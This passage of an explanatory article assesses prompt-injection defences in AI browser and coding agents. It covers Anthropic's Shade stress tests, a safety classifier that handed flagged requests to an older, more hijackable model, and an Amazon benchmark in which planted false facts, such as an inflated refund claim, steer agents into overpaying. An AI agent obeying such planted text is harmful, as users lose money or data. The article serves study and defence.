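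Anthropic considers this a stress test rather than a forecast, arguing that real attackers don't know the exact system they are attacking and that repeated attempts increase their risk of getting caught. This argument is weaker for a consumer product, because anyone can sign up and practise on their own account, as the LLMail-Inject winner suggested. But few attackers could train a system like Shade, and none would have Anthropic's test scenarios to train it on.

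The figures for Fable 5.1 are harder to interpret because an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead when a classifier flags a request as possible hacking. The classifier diverted about 64% of the requests in the stronger test, and all the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8. None worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but those attacks may have been easier to resist, since the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking. Either way, a safeguard against misuse passed users to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on this interaction.

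The same substitution, which only the September test included, probably explains why the original Shade's rate against Opus 5 was 0.56% in July and 2.68% in September. Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking.

### What the companies leave out

Anthropic publishes more detail than most, but neither card's account of these tests says what share of harmless web pages or actions the detector and auto mode wrongly block. The result of 0 of 129 is hard to judge without that figure, because a defence can stop most attacks by blocking much of the agent's ordinary work too, as PIGuard did in several studies. A live contest in which outsiders attack Opus 5 for rewards was still being set up in July, and the card had no results from it.

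The other companies have published less. OpenAI gave only a ratio for GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement on direct injection, and Google published no success rates when it retested the calendar attacks on Gemini. The best public comparison of the companies' models therefore comes from Gray Swan, as reported by Anthropic, whose own models ranked first.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are also no longer Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic announced their successors on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

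### Is the problem nearly solved?

The Decoder wrote in its headline about the July results that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers. OpenAI had written in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Schneier accepted that Opus 5 resists injection better but maintained that nobody can prevent it in general.

More than one test result supports The Decoder's reading. Anthropic repeated the browser test in September with 110 scenarios, and with auto mode no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5.1. One attack succeeded against Fable 5, after Opus 4.8 had taken over. The two layers also work separately, so an attacker whose text fools the detector must still get the model to take an action that the classifier permits.

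But the testers wrote the September attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then tried them on the newer ones. Nobody has published results for a browser version of the stronger Shade against auto mode. In coding tests with the detector running, that kind of attacker succeeded in 35 to 40 of the 40 scenarios, depending on the model, although those tests didn't include the classifier that blocks actions. The product has withstood two sets of attacks, at least one of which was written for another model, and that isn't enough evidence to call the problem "solved".

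OpenAI's and Schneier's views are consistent with everything in the tables, but this counts only partly in their favour, because no test result short of a proof could contradict them. Their views also don't help anyone decide whether to let an assistant read their mail. The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is more useful for that decision. Before any safeguards were added, an attack in a browser succeeded nearly a third of the time against the older model and about one time in 27 against the newer one. An occasional criminal using a copied attack will mostly fail against the best current products, but a determined attacker with a valuable target might succeed.

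### Do these tests cover summaries?

Nearly all of these tests count an attack as successful if the model takes an action, such as sending a file or making a payment. If the attack instead made the model put the wrong amount in a summary, the tests would usually count that as a success for the defence.

*Beyond Instruction Override*, a November 2026 benchmark from Amazon by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, comes closer. It examines attacks that leave the user's task in place but alter its result. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the shop's order record, which allows $899.99. In the evidence, the buyer claims that the correct refund is $1,074.99. An agent that believes the buyer still settles the dispute, but pays $175 too much.

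The buyer's claim needn't contain any instruction. Zhang and colleagues therefore count planted text as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its author has no authority to make, whether it is worded as a command or as a statement of fact. This definition is wider than the one most researchers use, and it would cover a good deal of ordinary lying by people who deal with an AI agent.

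The benchmark has 90 cases, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. For each case, the researchers wrote several attacks with the same harmful outcome but different reasoning. Some gave the agent a result to aim for, which resembles ordinary injection. Others misstated a rule, a consequence or a current fact. The researchers ran 1,433 attacks on each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, and tried seven defences. The table gives averages across the models for some of the defences.

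| Defence | All attacks | Attacks that set a new aim | Attacks that misstated a current fact | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | 10.4% | 6.3% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, detector only | 6.6% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 12.4% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

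DRIFT's detector removed most attacks that gave the agent a new goal, but it missed false statements of fact much more often. False statements were still harder to detect after the researchers reworded all the attacks to avoid detection. Progent, which did well in AutoDojo, made almost no difference here because it checks whether the agent uses permitted tools, and paying a refund is permitted. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but completed only about one task in seven.

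The researchers reworded these attacks against a separate detector, not against the defences in the table, so a determined attacker could probably do better. The overall success rate of 17.0% with no defence is also fairly low, possibly in part because the user told the agent which source to trust. When Sonnet 4.5 or GLM-5 openly resisted an attack, it referred to that source about 99% of the time.

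A summary feature rarely has a more reliable source to check a claim against. In 38 of the 90 cases the harm was in free text, such as the body of an email, which is close to what a summariser writes. But the agent could always check the claim against a better source, such as the order record. Someone who presses "Summarise" on an invoice gives the model one email and no second record of the amount. Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases. They call it misinformation when a source is wrong about a fact the task relies on it for, and detecting this usually takes independent evidence.

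Gibney's invoice experiment did count wrong amounts and dates, but it used a single prepared attack on a summariser with none of the recommended protections. A proper test would let an attacker revise the email after each failure against a protected summariser, and would check every figure in the summary. Ma and colleagues note that AutoDojo's method also works for attacks on the final answer, so the tools for such a test already exist.
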